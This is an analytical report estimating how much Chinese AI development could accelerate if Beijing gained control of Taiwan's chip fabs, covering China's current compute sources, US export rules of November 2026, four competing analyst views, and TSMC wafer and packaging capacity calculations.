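# How fast Chinese AI could advance if Beijing redirected Taiwan's chip output to its own model training

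## Taiwan's AI chips and China's present supply of compute

Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models. The main producer is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. Chinese AI developers are short of these chips, chiefly because the United States restricts what they may buy. Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China and has not ruled out taking it by force. If Beijing gained control of the island's chip output, it could assign the chips to Chinese AI developers, a step this report calls redirection.

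How far redirection would speed up Chinese AI depends first on compute, the computing power available for training and running models. According to *AI chips*, a data page from the research group Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, the chips sold in one year have about one and a half times the compute of all the chips sold in earlier years combined. A country with little installed compute could therefore catch up quickly by capturing the supply of new chips, provided that production continued.

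### From design to data centre

American firms such as Nvidia and AMD lead the design of AI chips, and Huawei is the leading Chinese designer. Factories called fabs make the chips on silicon wafers, using lithography machines to print the circuits. Each generation of chipmaking technology is called a process node, and newer nodes pack transistors more densely. TSMC's newest nodes need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute, notes that ASML has restricted their export to China. SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry, uses older equipment, which limits its transistor density. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, against 224 million for TSMC's N3P, the node used for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

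Chipmakers cut each wafer into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. A die can reach about 850 square millimetres, but one defect can ruin it, so the yield (the share of dies that work) drops steeply as the area grows. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them reportedly made by TSMC. Its successor, the Ascend 950, depends much more on SMIC, and Huawei shrank the dies to about 400 square millimetres, probably to get a tolerable yield from SMIC's less mature process.

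High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the logic die and consists of stacked memory dies that hold data and feed it to the processor. Two South Korean firms, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of it. A separate manufacturing step, called advanced packaging, joins the memory to the logic dies. TSMC's method, CoWoS, places them side by side on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon with dense copper wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM in one package. The finished chips are tested, then built into servers for data centres. Nvidia relies on TSMC's plants in Taiwan for most of both the manufacturing and the packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

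Taiwan's control over the AI chip supply chain therefore comes from making logic dies and packaging them. The leading designs come from the United States, the EUV machines from the Netherlands and most of the memory from South Korea, and China would not gain control of any of these sources by taking Taiwan.

Because chips differ so much in power, analysts count compute in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the rated arithmetic performance of a single Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. Analysts convert a stock of chips to H100e by dividing the chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. The H20, which Nvidia cut down for the Chinese market to comply with US rules, rates at about 0.15 H100e. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by the China-focused newsletter ChinaTalk, puts Chinese customers'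 H20 purchases at about 1,495,000 chips, or roughly 224,000 H100e (1,495,000 × 0.15).

A known weakness of the unit is that it ignores memory and software. The H20 has unusually fast memory and may well beat an H100 at inference (running a finished model), while Huawei's chips probably deliver less in practice than their rating because their software is immature. Rated arithmetic speed is a better guide to performance in training than in inference, though it still overstates the performance of Huawei's chips.

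### Three routes to redirection

Bloomberg Economics has modelled five paths for relations across the Taiwan Strait over the next five years, from war to rapprochement. Three kinds of outcome could put Taiwan's chips in Chinese data centres.

If China seized Taiwan by war, Bloomberg Economics believes damage to the fabs might be unavoidable even if nobody targeted them, and engineers might be reluctant to work. For a war that the United States joins, its model sets US-China trade at zero and cuts Taiwan's economy by 40%. Beijing would then control the fabs, but a trade embargo would cut them off from the foreign companies that equip and supply them. The Bloomberg analysts do not think war looks imminent, because China's leaders probably still see an all-out attack as too risky.

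In a coerced takeover, Beijing gains control by blockade or pressure without full war. It might announce that a new customs authority will inspect everything entering and leaving the island. The chip plants would be much more likely to survive intact than in a full war. Trade would also suffer less. The blockade scenario assumes 50% tariffs between the United States and China instead of a complete halt to trade. But the plants need deliveries from abroad, and foreign suppliers would have to decide whether to keep serving plants controlled by Beijing.

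A negotiated settlement could open Taiwan's chip output to China. Bloomberg Economics calls détente possible but unlikely. A settlement would disrupt the fabs least, because staff, machines and suppliers would stay in place. Even with an agreement between Taipei and Beijing, however, TSMC would need Washington's permission to make advanced AI chips for Chinese designers, or would have to defy US export controls, which apply to foundries abroad.

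Huawei has already obtained, by deception, a small part of what open access to TSMC could yield. It used a proxy company to have TSMC make about 3 million dies on a 7-nanometre process. Heim, then head of compute research at a RAND policy centre, estimated in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that those dies provide as much compute as roughly 1 million H100s. That is more compute than Huawei will produce in all of 2026, and it came from an older node at a fab operating without disruption.

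### What Chinese developers have now

At the end of 2026, the United States has far more AI compute than China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* presents a chip imports explorer that uses customs records and production data to estimate where chips end up. It estimates that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The explorer counts chips by location, so the 10% excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, such as Nvidia chips in Malaysia.

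ChinaTalk's April count did include rented chips. It reached about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, from four channels:

| Channel | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |

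A colleague separately estimated the compute that China's AI workloads would need and also got about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk is somewhat suspicious of the match, since the second method involves a good deal of guesswork and the errors in the two estimates may cancel out. The total was higher later in the year. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts it at 4.6 million H100e in 2026 and expects 8.8 million in 2027, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

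Huawei dominates Chinese AI chip production. Epoch AI estimates that the company will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, worth 880,000 H100e. Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips, each much more powerful, worth 23 million H100e in total. Measured in H100e, Huawei's output is therefore under 4% of Nvidia's, and only 6% even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of rated compute within China, though largely because official Nvidia exports stopped.

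Some chips counted as Chinese-made contain foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Of the 1.5 million chips for 2026, Epoch attributes about 430,000 to leftover Samsung memory and memory smuggled in during 2025. Half of the total, 750,000 chips, use slower memory because HBM is scarce. Epoch projects that the foreign stockpile will run out this year, so some of Huawei's present output uses the last of its Taiwanese and Korean parts.

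Legal imports have shrunk each time the US tightened its rules. Chinese firms could buy Nvidia's A100 until October 2022, then the slightly weakened A800 and H800 for a year, then the H20 until April 2025. Most of the 460,000 H100 equivalents in ChinaTalk's table date from those three periods.

Estimates of the smuggled share of China's compute differ largely because they use different totals. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 smuggled H100e through the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The Institute for Progress puts the share at about a fifth, as Mint reports. Epoch counts only chips physically in China. Its figures imply about 1.2 million H100e of legal and home-made compute, which brings the total to about 1.9 million and the smuggled share to 35%. The Institute for Progress includes capacity that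 Chinese firms rent abroad, and it counts a year later. Adding ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million rented H100e to Epoch's total lowers Epoch's smuggled share to about 23%. The institute's estimate of the number of smuggled chips is higher than Epoch's, at about 920,000 H100e (a fifth of 4.6 million).

The true number is very uncertain. Epoch started from indictments and press investigations, then scaled up to account for undetected cases, but it could not say with confidence whether authorities and reporters detect 10% of the smuggling or 80%.

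Renting chips abroad may be the most important channel for new models. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November, cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that found signs of Blackwell use in six leading models from four Chinese labs, which could only have rented or smuggled the chips. This suggests that Chinese developers can use distant data centres for large training runs, which ChinaTalk had doubted in its April count because of connection delays. Rented chips are also in much larger clusters than Chinese ones. By ChinaTalk's new model, rented capacity is about a fifth of all Chinese compute but a third of the compute fit for training the most advanced models, or some 1.2 million H100e. Nearly all the overseas capacity that Epoch tracks at sites with links to Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

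### The American rules of November 2026 and Beijing's own block

The rental trade grew out of a gap in the law. US export controls covered shipments of chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs them, had advised that they did not cover sales of computing capacity, because nothing is shipped to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new rule as a significant exception to that guidance. BIS now maintains that its October 2023 ban on chips "for an entity" in China always covered rentals, a position that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) openly mocks.

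The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows it will give a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the regulators' measure of rated computing power. That is about 760 H100s, a very small cluster. The rule can also apply to chips already installed. If a foreign data centre later makes them available to such a customer, the operator must obtain permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence as well, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Some operators already serving Chinese clients have until 17 February 2027 to get authorisation, according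 to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

The rule also affects Taiwan directly. Until November, foundries and packaging firms could clear advanced chips for Chinese designers by certifying the orders themselves. BIS has closed that route, and TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, according to Financial Times reporting that ChinaTalk cites. Chinese technology companies were thus still legally receiving a small supply of Taiwanese chips, which is now shrinking.

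How much the rule will slow China depends on enforcement. ChinaTalk estimates that every additional 10 percentage points of rented compute the rule stops will delay China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Chinese firms have ways around the rule. It exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks videos or products, and a company widely active in short video could claim that much of its compute qualifies. Data centres inside the United States also remain open to Chinese tenants, because sales to firms operating there are not exports and BIS has few tools to restrict such access, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out in May. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares the compute installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, including rentals. It estimates that robust enforcement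 against renting and smuggling, together with an end to licences for Nvidia's H200, would widen the American advantage in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times.

The H200 is an exception because the main barrier to importing it is Chinese policy. Washington began allowing exports in January 2026, subject to case-by-case licences and a 25% duty, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The Institute for Progress estimates that the chip is almost six times as powerful as the H20. Mint reports that Beijing has in effect blocked imports of the H200 to push local companies towards domestic chips, although Tom's Hardware notes official exceptions in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

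ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, nearly as much compute as China rents in total. BIS returned the applications without action. A large number of H200s are reportedly sitting in Hong Kong, and Beijing could ease part of the shortage by letting those chips into the mainland, even if nothing changed in Taiwan.

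## Four views of what China would gain

Letting more H200s into the mainland would give Chinese developers some relief at little risk. Taking control of Taiwan's fabs would be far riskier, and analysts disagree about whether it would help Chinese AI at all. Some expect a direct gain, with China running the fabs and acquiring a huge supply of chips. Others expect little gain because the fabs would stand idle. A third possibility is a relative gain, in which China catches up because the United States loses more. The fourth is a shared loss, in which AI slows everywhere and the United States perhaps keeps its lead.

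Most people who hold these views were arguing about whether and how to defend Taiwan, and they mentioned AI compute as a side issue. Few of them gave figures for it.

### Direct gain: the fabs work for Beijing

In 2021 Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, told the Financial Times that the United States was "110 miles away from going from two generations ahead to maybe two generations behind". Taiwan is roughly 110 miles from the Chinese coast. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, disputes both Work's remark and a Chinese economist's 2022 statement that China must seize TSMC if it ever faced sanctions like those on Russia. The Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank, describes a related fear that Beijing would use the captured chips to "turbocharge its military modernization".

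*Silicon Hegemon* (2023), by Collins of Rice University's Baker Institute and Erickson of the US Naval War College, presents the case in the most detail. It describes a scenario in which China coerces Taiwan into a takeover in 2027. The Chinese military holds months of live-fire exercises around the island, insurers warn ships away, food and fuel run low, and Washington declines to open a route by force. Beijing assures TSMC's suppliers and customers that their shipments will be safe, as will the coal and gas shipments for the power plants that supply the fabs. TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion. Chinese state investors then offer to buy 51% of the company, and Beijing promises to protect traffic to the island once the sale closes.

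A year later, in the longer *Annexation of Taiwan*, Collins and Erickson (2024) call this scenario "Silicon Škoda Works", after the Czechoslovak arms maker that Nazi Germany took over just before the Second World War. Taiwan stays nominally sovereign, but Chinese state-controlled entities get TSMC with its plants and staff unharmed. Beijing could then reserve the most powerful chips for Chinese firms, giving cloud companies such as Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent the hardware that export controls now keep from them.

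China would also acquire the people who know how to run the fabs. Collins and Erickson compare this with Operation Paperclip, which brought more than 1,600 German rocket specialists to America after the Second World War. The US Army estimated that their skills advanced its rocket programmes by ten years.

Collins and Erickson doubt that Washington could cut the fabs off from machines and materials. Suppliers such as ASML and Japan's Shin-Etsu now follow American rules because they would rather lose Chinese customers than anger Washington. They would take Washington's threats less seriously if it had just let Beijing choke Taiwan's trade. Collins and Erickson liken cutting off TSMC to a murder-suicide pact, because allied governments would also lose their own main source of advanced chips.

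Foreign governments would tolerate a Chinese-owned TSMC because it kept selling them chips, and Collins and Erickson suggest that Beijing might keep up most sales, even to American firms, for that reason. But chips that go to Nvidia's American customers would not be available to Chinese developers, and the more output Beijing redirected, the less reason the suppliers' governments would have to keep the fabs running. Direct gain therefore requires willing staff, willing suppliers, and a government in Beijing that is ready to give up some of its leverage to get more compute.

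Collins and Erickson call the takeover a low-probability, high-impact event, and their earlier paper lists ways it could fail. Engineers might refuse to work for a company that Beijing controls, or might work less carefully, and even slight carelessness could wreck output. US-based investors hold 41% of the TSMC shares traded in Taiwan, and American authorities could declare a coerced sale void.

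### What players did in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about a race to build advanced AI, provides some evidence that people who follow AI closely find the direct-gain argument natural. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) review 43 games that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

Two of the four teams play the governments of the United States and China, and the other two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents about two years. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which it can invent freely, and divides its research effort among technologies on a preset tree. Teams commit to their moves before they learn what the others have done, and they may keep those moves secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, using scores for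 each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power, and often a roll of the dice.

In around a third of the most recent games, compute was the leading factor in China's moves against Taiwan, and Chinese forces invaded and took over TSMC's plants. These takeovers set American and other Western AI companies back significantly, but they helped China only in the games where the Chinese side managed to restart production. Across all the games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that Taiwan came up often but was generally not a "game changer", and that disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it.

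That third is not the probability of an invasion. The games also did not test whether captured fabs would run, because a facilitator decided such matters. The three facilitators had also designed the game. Players came mostly from Europe and North America (21 games took place in Britain and 7 in the United States), and many were much more comfortable playing Western roles than Chinese ones. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk.

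At least 39 of the 43 games included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. When such people try to think like China's leaders, they quite often decide that compute is worth an invasion, though the leaders themselves may see it differently.

### Little gain: the fabs stand idle

In an analysis from around September 2022, Defense Priorities calls captured fabs a "hollow prize". It argues that fighting would probably damage the plants. If they survived, Beijing would struggle to keep TSMC's engineers and use their knowledge. Even with both the plants and the engineers, China would need machines, parts and chemicals that the United States and its allies could withhold and for which it has no adequate substitutes. Any fab that kept running would soon fall behind its foreign rivals, which would continue to get new equipment.

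Taiwan's officials have said much the same. According to 3DTested's *Taiwan Security Bureau*, Chen Ming-tong, then head of the National Security Bureau, told legislators that China might get the golden hen but that it would lay no golden eggs. The National Interest's *In a Cross-Strait Scenario, Taiwan’s Semiconductors are Irrelevant* adds that a war would probably last weeks. Machines that had lost their power, water and operators would need refurbishing or rebuilding, and it is unclear whether TSMC's staff could do that without foreign help.

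This reasoning is strongest for a takeover by war. It is weaker for a coerced takeover, because an embargo would then also hurt the governments that imposed it. Most of it would not apply to a settlement that included Washington.

It is also less clear how long the fabs would stay idle. Defense Priorities finds support in a 2021 report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. But the commission claimed only that uncontrolled shutdowns would damage equipment that takes months or years to repair or replace, and that embargoes would leave Beijing without the resources to operate the fabs "in the immediate term". Fabs that took two years to restart would not help Beijing during a short war, but they could still matter a great deal in a decade-long contest over AI.

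The argument is out of date in one respect. In 2022 SMIC had only just produced a 7-nanometre chip, slowly and at a yield far below its foreign rivals'. It now makes dies for Huawei's newest AI chips, so any claim about what China cannot replace needs to be recent. But SMIC works without EUV machines, so its progress does not show that Chinese suppliers could keep TSMC's fabs going.

Beijing does not appear to be counting on the fabs either. *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, a September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations article by Sherry Hsiao, reports that Chinese regulators are weighing a proposal to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made at foreign foundries, including TSMC. Hsiao argues that a government intent on seizing Taiwan's chip capacity would not be reducing its AI industry's reliance on Taiwanese suppliers.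 That is a fair point about motive, but Beijing could still end up with the fabs if it took Taiwan for political reasons.

### Relative gain: the United States loses more

China might improve its position even if it got no chips from a captured fab. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue this in a short passage of *Superintelligence Strategy*, a long paper on AI and national security. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Their strategy combines deterrence, in which rival states threaten to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, with efforts to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and build national strength. They cite the risk to Taiwan as one reason to make AI chips at home.

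They expect AI chips to become a basis of economic power. If AI agents can do the work of skilled staff, a country's strength will depend on how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run it. The West now has a decisive advantage in chips, but it relies on Taiwan for the best ones. China, by their account, invests as much in its domestic chip industry every year as the United States committed in total under the CHIPS Act, its 2022 law to subsidise chip plants. They conclude that an invasion of Taiwan would set Western AI back far more than Chinese AI and could even give China a decisive advantage.

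This argument holds only if Chinese chip production survives the crisis reasonably well and production outside Taiwan is too small to make up for the American loss. Hendrycks and colleagues don't quantify either side's loss. They give especially little support for the step from a smaller American lead to a decisive Chinese advantage. American data centres would keep the chips they already had, and China would need to make enough of its own to overtake them.

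*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that export controls have weakened the "silicon shield", the old idea that Taiwan's chips protect the island because an attack would disrupt supplies that China needs too. China has less to lose from a halt at TSMC if it no longer gets the best chips. The American lead in AI rests largely on those chips, so if Chinese leaders came to believe that the lead was about to become insurmountable, they might see cutting off the supply as their best chance to close the gap.

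They would also have a reason to hurry, because cutting off the supply would achieve less as the United States became less dependent on Taiwan. TSMC is expanding its plants in Arizona, but Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States will be meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030. On this reasoning, the American rules of November 2026 have the side effect of reducing what Beijing would lose by shutting the fabs down, because they close routes by which Chinese developers could get Taiwanese chips.

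Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe a risk but do not predict an attack. They stress that Taiwan is above all a political matter for Beijing. China's economy is fragile, its armed forces have little combat experience, and its leaders may think that talk of human-level AI is overblown.

Hsiao concludes that the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. The part about Washington looks solid. Hsiao notes in the article that Nvidia's new Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 supply chain partners in Taiwan, and that OpenAI chose TSMC to make Jalapeño, its first in-house chip.

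The claim that China would lose much less is less certain. By ChinaTalk's April count, about two-thirds of the compute available to Chinese developers came from chips they had imported, smuggled or rented abroad, most of them made by TSMC. China would keep the chips on its own soil but could lose access to the rented ones, a little over a third of the total, in the first weeks of a crisis.

### Shared loss: AI slows everywhere

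The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war would leave both countries worse off. Its author expects one side or the other to destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry. China might capture some of TSMC's technology, but much of the company's edge lies in what its engineers know, and they would be hard to win over after a war. The main effect would be that everyone lost Taiwan's output.

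The author is much less sure who would then be ahead. China's own fabs might well survive, particularly if the war was not about AI. But they are not yet competitive, and the United States would almost certainly stop selling China chips and crack down on smuggling. The United States would still have TSMC's Arizona plant and whatever Intel could produce. The author therefore thinks it might keep a good part of its compute advantage, depending on how quickly its domestic output grew compared with China's. If each side disabled the other's fabs, America's larger stock of existing chips might matter more. The author claims no expertise on China and calls most of this speculation.

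Others agree that the damage would be widespread. In Rest of World's *Taiwan's chips power the global economy. China holds the leverage*, Eyck Freymann, a Hoover fellow at Stanford who wrote a book on deterring a war over Taiwan, says that the economic shock would be far larger than any in the postwar period. *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*, an April 2026 opinion piece in The Straits Times, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that a blockade or the loss of Taiwan's chip capacity would be "an economic apocalypse".

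These warnings are about the world economy, and they do not settle who would lead in AI afterwards. The Straits Times piece adds that investors have bet heavily in the stock market on the big American technology companies and their AI spending. A crash would hurt everyone, but it could deprive American developers of money as well as chips, which might well narrow the American lead.

The effect on AI also depends on how long the disruption lasts. Collins and Erickson think replacement production lines elsewhere would take at least two to three years, and more realistically five. The forum post cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that global processor output would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. The shorter disruptions would be a bad setback for AI, but in a 15-year disruption, present comparisons between American and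 Chinese developers would hardly matter.

The same post describes one way China could gain a lot. Beijing might use a blockade or other pressure to extract concessions, or Taiwan's output might become part of a peace deal. Washington could then agree to loosen export controls, or even give China access to technology from TSMC or ASML. A US government that did not take advanced AI very seriously might not see this as a large concession, and might even welcome a new market for American companies.

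### Which of these can be true together

The "little gain" and "relative gain" views can both be true, because the first is about how many chips China would get and the second is about China's position compared with the United States. In an invented example, the United States has 70 units of compute and China has 10, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of their present shares. In a normal year, they would add 100 and 5 units respectively.

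| Situation after one year | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disruption | 170 | 15 | 11 to 1 |
| Taiwan's fabs idle, Chinese plants mostly unaffected | 80 | 13 | 6 to 1 |
| Taiwan's fabs idle, Chinese plants badly hit, more American output elsewhere | 100 | 11 | 9 to 1 |
| Taiwan's fabs run for China | 80 | 50 | 1.6 to 1 |

If Taiwan's fabs stand idle and Chinese plants keep producing, China ends the year with 13 units of compute instead of 15. It gains nothing in absolute terms, but the American lead shrinks by almost half. The outcome is also a shared loss, because both countries lose compute and the United States is still well ahead. China is nowhere near a decisive advantage, and it will not get one while the United States adds more chips each year than China does.

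Analysts can also appear to disagree only because they use different baselines. In the example, the United States starts with a lead of 7 to 1. If it ends with 9 to 1, one analyst can say that it has extended its lead, while another can say that China has gained ground because the lead would have been 11 to 1 without the disruption.

The direct-gain and little-gain views contradict each other, but their proponents mostly have different kinds of takeover in mind. Collins and Erickson describe a coerced takeover that leaves the plants untouched, while Defense Priorities mainly describes an invasion. Some authors accept both possibilities. In *Taiwan*, Collins, Erickson and Pottinger (2024) warn that Beijing could control nearly the whole supply of the most advanced chips if the fabs stayed operational, but concede that foundries captured intact "might struggle mightily to recover to prewar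 production levels". In that case, they argue, the world would have to make do with older kinds of chips, which China is on course to lead in producing. This would give Beijing commercial leverage over makers of cars and machinery, but older chips are of little use for training large AI models.

Each group's forecast also suits its policy advice. Collins and Erickson want Washington to do more to deter Beijing, and they stress how much China could gain. Defense Priorities wants Washington to avoid a war over Taiwan, and it stresses how little the fabs would be worth to Beijing. Hendrycks and colleagues want more chip plants in Western countries, and they stress how much the West could lose. They may all be sincere, but agreement among people who favor the same policy is weak evidence that their forecast is right.

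No published forecast appears to follow Taiwan's fabs from capture through restart to the training of Chinese models. Bloomberg Economics has modelled how its scenarios would affect trade and output. In Intelligence Rising, a facilitator decides whether the fabs restart. AI forecasters tend to leave out a war that starts for reasons unrelated to AI. The forum post criticises the AI Futures Project, a well-known forecasting group, for not mentioning the possibility of such a conflict in its overall forecasts, and asks people with more expertise to model one.

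### Six questions that divide the views

1. How much compute could Taiwan's fabs supply? A direct gain would transform Chinese AI only if the output that Beijing could redirect were large compared with what Chinese developers already have.
2. Would the fabs run under Beijing's control, and how soon? People who expect a direct gain think that staff and suppliers would mostly carry on. People who expect little gain think that they would not, or that the delay would be too long to matter.
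3. Could China find enough high-bandwidth memory? Control of TSMC would not secure the supply from South Korea.
4. How long would it take to turn chips into training runs? Chinese developers would need servers, data centres and electricity before they could use a sudden increase in supply.
5. What would the United States and China each lose? The answer decides between a relative gain for China and a shared loss that leaves the American lead largely in place.
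6. How far would the extra compute move Chinese models? All four views treat chips as a main source of strength in AI, and all of them matter less if other things hold Chinese developers back.

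## How much compute Taiwan's fabs could supply

In 2026 Taiwan's plants will produce AI chips with the computing power of roughly 27 million H100s, about 30 times Huawei's production. At current output, redirection could give Chinese developers at most this much compute a year. The estimate assumes that the fabs run normally, that memory is plentiful and that the chips keep their American designs (Chinese designs would get less compute from the same silicon). It is based on two calculations, one starting from TSMC's wafers and the other from the chips its customers sell.

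### From one wafer to H100e

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components links wafers to chips with a simple formula. Rearranged, it reads:

working chips per wafer = (dies per wafer ÷ dies per chip) × die yield × packaging yield

Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200, for example, has two logic dies of about 800 square millimetres each, which TSMC makes on a 4-nanometre process in its N5 family. Epoch excludes a 3-millimetre rim from each 300-millimetre wafer, which leaves enough area for 85 dies, but only about 62 fit because the dies are rectangular and the wafer is round.

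Die yields at advanced nodes are typically between 50% and 85%. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that the logic in each B200 costs $900, or $450 for each of its two dies. A 4-nanometre wafer costs about $18,500, which implies that TSMC gets about 41 good dies from each one, a yield of 66%.

When packaging fails, the logic dies and memory in the package are lost too. The older version of CoWoS succeeds 95% to 99% of the time. Blackwell uses a more complex version, CoWoS-L, which began with lower yields. Epoch estimates that failures added about $1,000 (range $420 to $1,700) to the cost of a B200, which implies a packaging yield of around 80%. The yield has improved since, and 90% is a reasonable guess for now.

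| Step | Result for one logic wafer |
|---|---|
| Dies that fit on the wafer | 62 |
| Working dies (66% yield) | 41 |
| Complete pairs of dies | 20 |
| Working B200s (90% packaging yield) | 18 |
| Compute, at 2.53 H100e per B200 | 46 H100e |

The rating of 2.53 H100e per chip comes from Epoch AI's sales data. The same wafer would supply only 31 H100e with a die yield of 50% and a packaging yield of 80%, and 65 H100e with yields of 85% and 98%.

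Newer chips on TSMC's N3 node fall in the same range. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, calculates how many more AI chips TSMC could make if it diverted wafers from smartphones. About 109,000 wafers, a quarter of the year's N3 smartphone wafers, would make roughly 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7 chips or 0.7 million of Nvidia's Rubins, which is about 14 TPUs or 6 Rubins per wafer. A TPU v7 provides 2.3 H100e, so a wafer of them provides about 32. A Rubin provides roughly 9 H100e if its 8-bit speed is half its 4-bit speed, which gives about 57 per wafer. The number of Rubins per wafer may be low because Nvidia's Rubin servers also use N3 silicon for other chips, including the Vera processors and the networking switches.

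Packaging uses separate wafers for the interposers. Epoch prices a CoWoS-L wafer at $17,000 and the packaging of one B200 at $1,100, so a wafer must hold about 15 packages. Packaging failures reduce that to 13 or 14 working chips, with about 34 H100e of compute. Each wafer of B200 logic therefore needs about one and a third packaging wafers.

### TSMC's capacity in 2026 and 2027

TSMC does not disclose its CoWoS capacity, and outside estimates for 2026 range from 90,000 to 140,000 wafers a month. Epoch uses 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of the year. The market research firm TrendForce (2026) reported in June that TSMC could reach 120,000 to 140,000. AI Gossip (2026), a post on an investors' forum, relays a media report that cites unnamed suppliers and gives 130,000 for 2026 and at least 200,000 for 2027.

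Investors' projections that TrendForce relayed in April look lower, at about 1.3 million units for 2026 and 2 million for 2027. If the units are wafers, that is about 108,000 a month in 2026 and 167,000 a month in 2027.

The two sets mostly agree if the monthly figures describe capacity at the end of each year. If capacity rises steadily from 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 130,000 at the end of 2026, it averages 100,000 a month in 2026, or 1.2 million wafers for the year. A further steady rise to 200,000 a month by the end of 2027 would give just under 2 million wafers for that year.

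TSMC is a little more cautious, expecting CoWoS capacity to grow by more than 80% a year between 2022 and 2027, according to TrendForce. Epoch puts capacity at the end of 2023 at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month. Growth of exactly 80% a year from there would bring it to between 136,000 and 168,000 by the end of 2027, so reaching 200,000 would require faster growth than TSMC's minimum.

Epoch estimates logic wafer output by dividing TSMC's revenue from each node by the price of a wafer. It estimates that TSMC completed 1.28 million N3 wafers in 2025, including 400,000 in the last quarter. SemiAnalysis counts 385,000 for that quarter. TSMC can add little N3 capacity quickly because it has run out of cleanroom space, so the last quarter's rate of 1.6 million wafers a year is a reasonable estimate for 2026.

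| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS wafers a month at year-end | about 130,000 | about 200,000 |
| CoWoS wafers over the year | 1.2 to 1.3 million | about 2 million |
| N3 wafers over the year | about 1.6 million | more than 1.6 million |
| Share of N3 going to AI | just under 60% | 86% |

Chiam and colleagues projected the AI shares, which include the ordinary processors and networking chips that go into AI servers. At those shares, AI would use more than 900,000 N3 wafers in 2026 and about 1.4 million in 2027.

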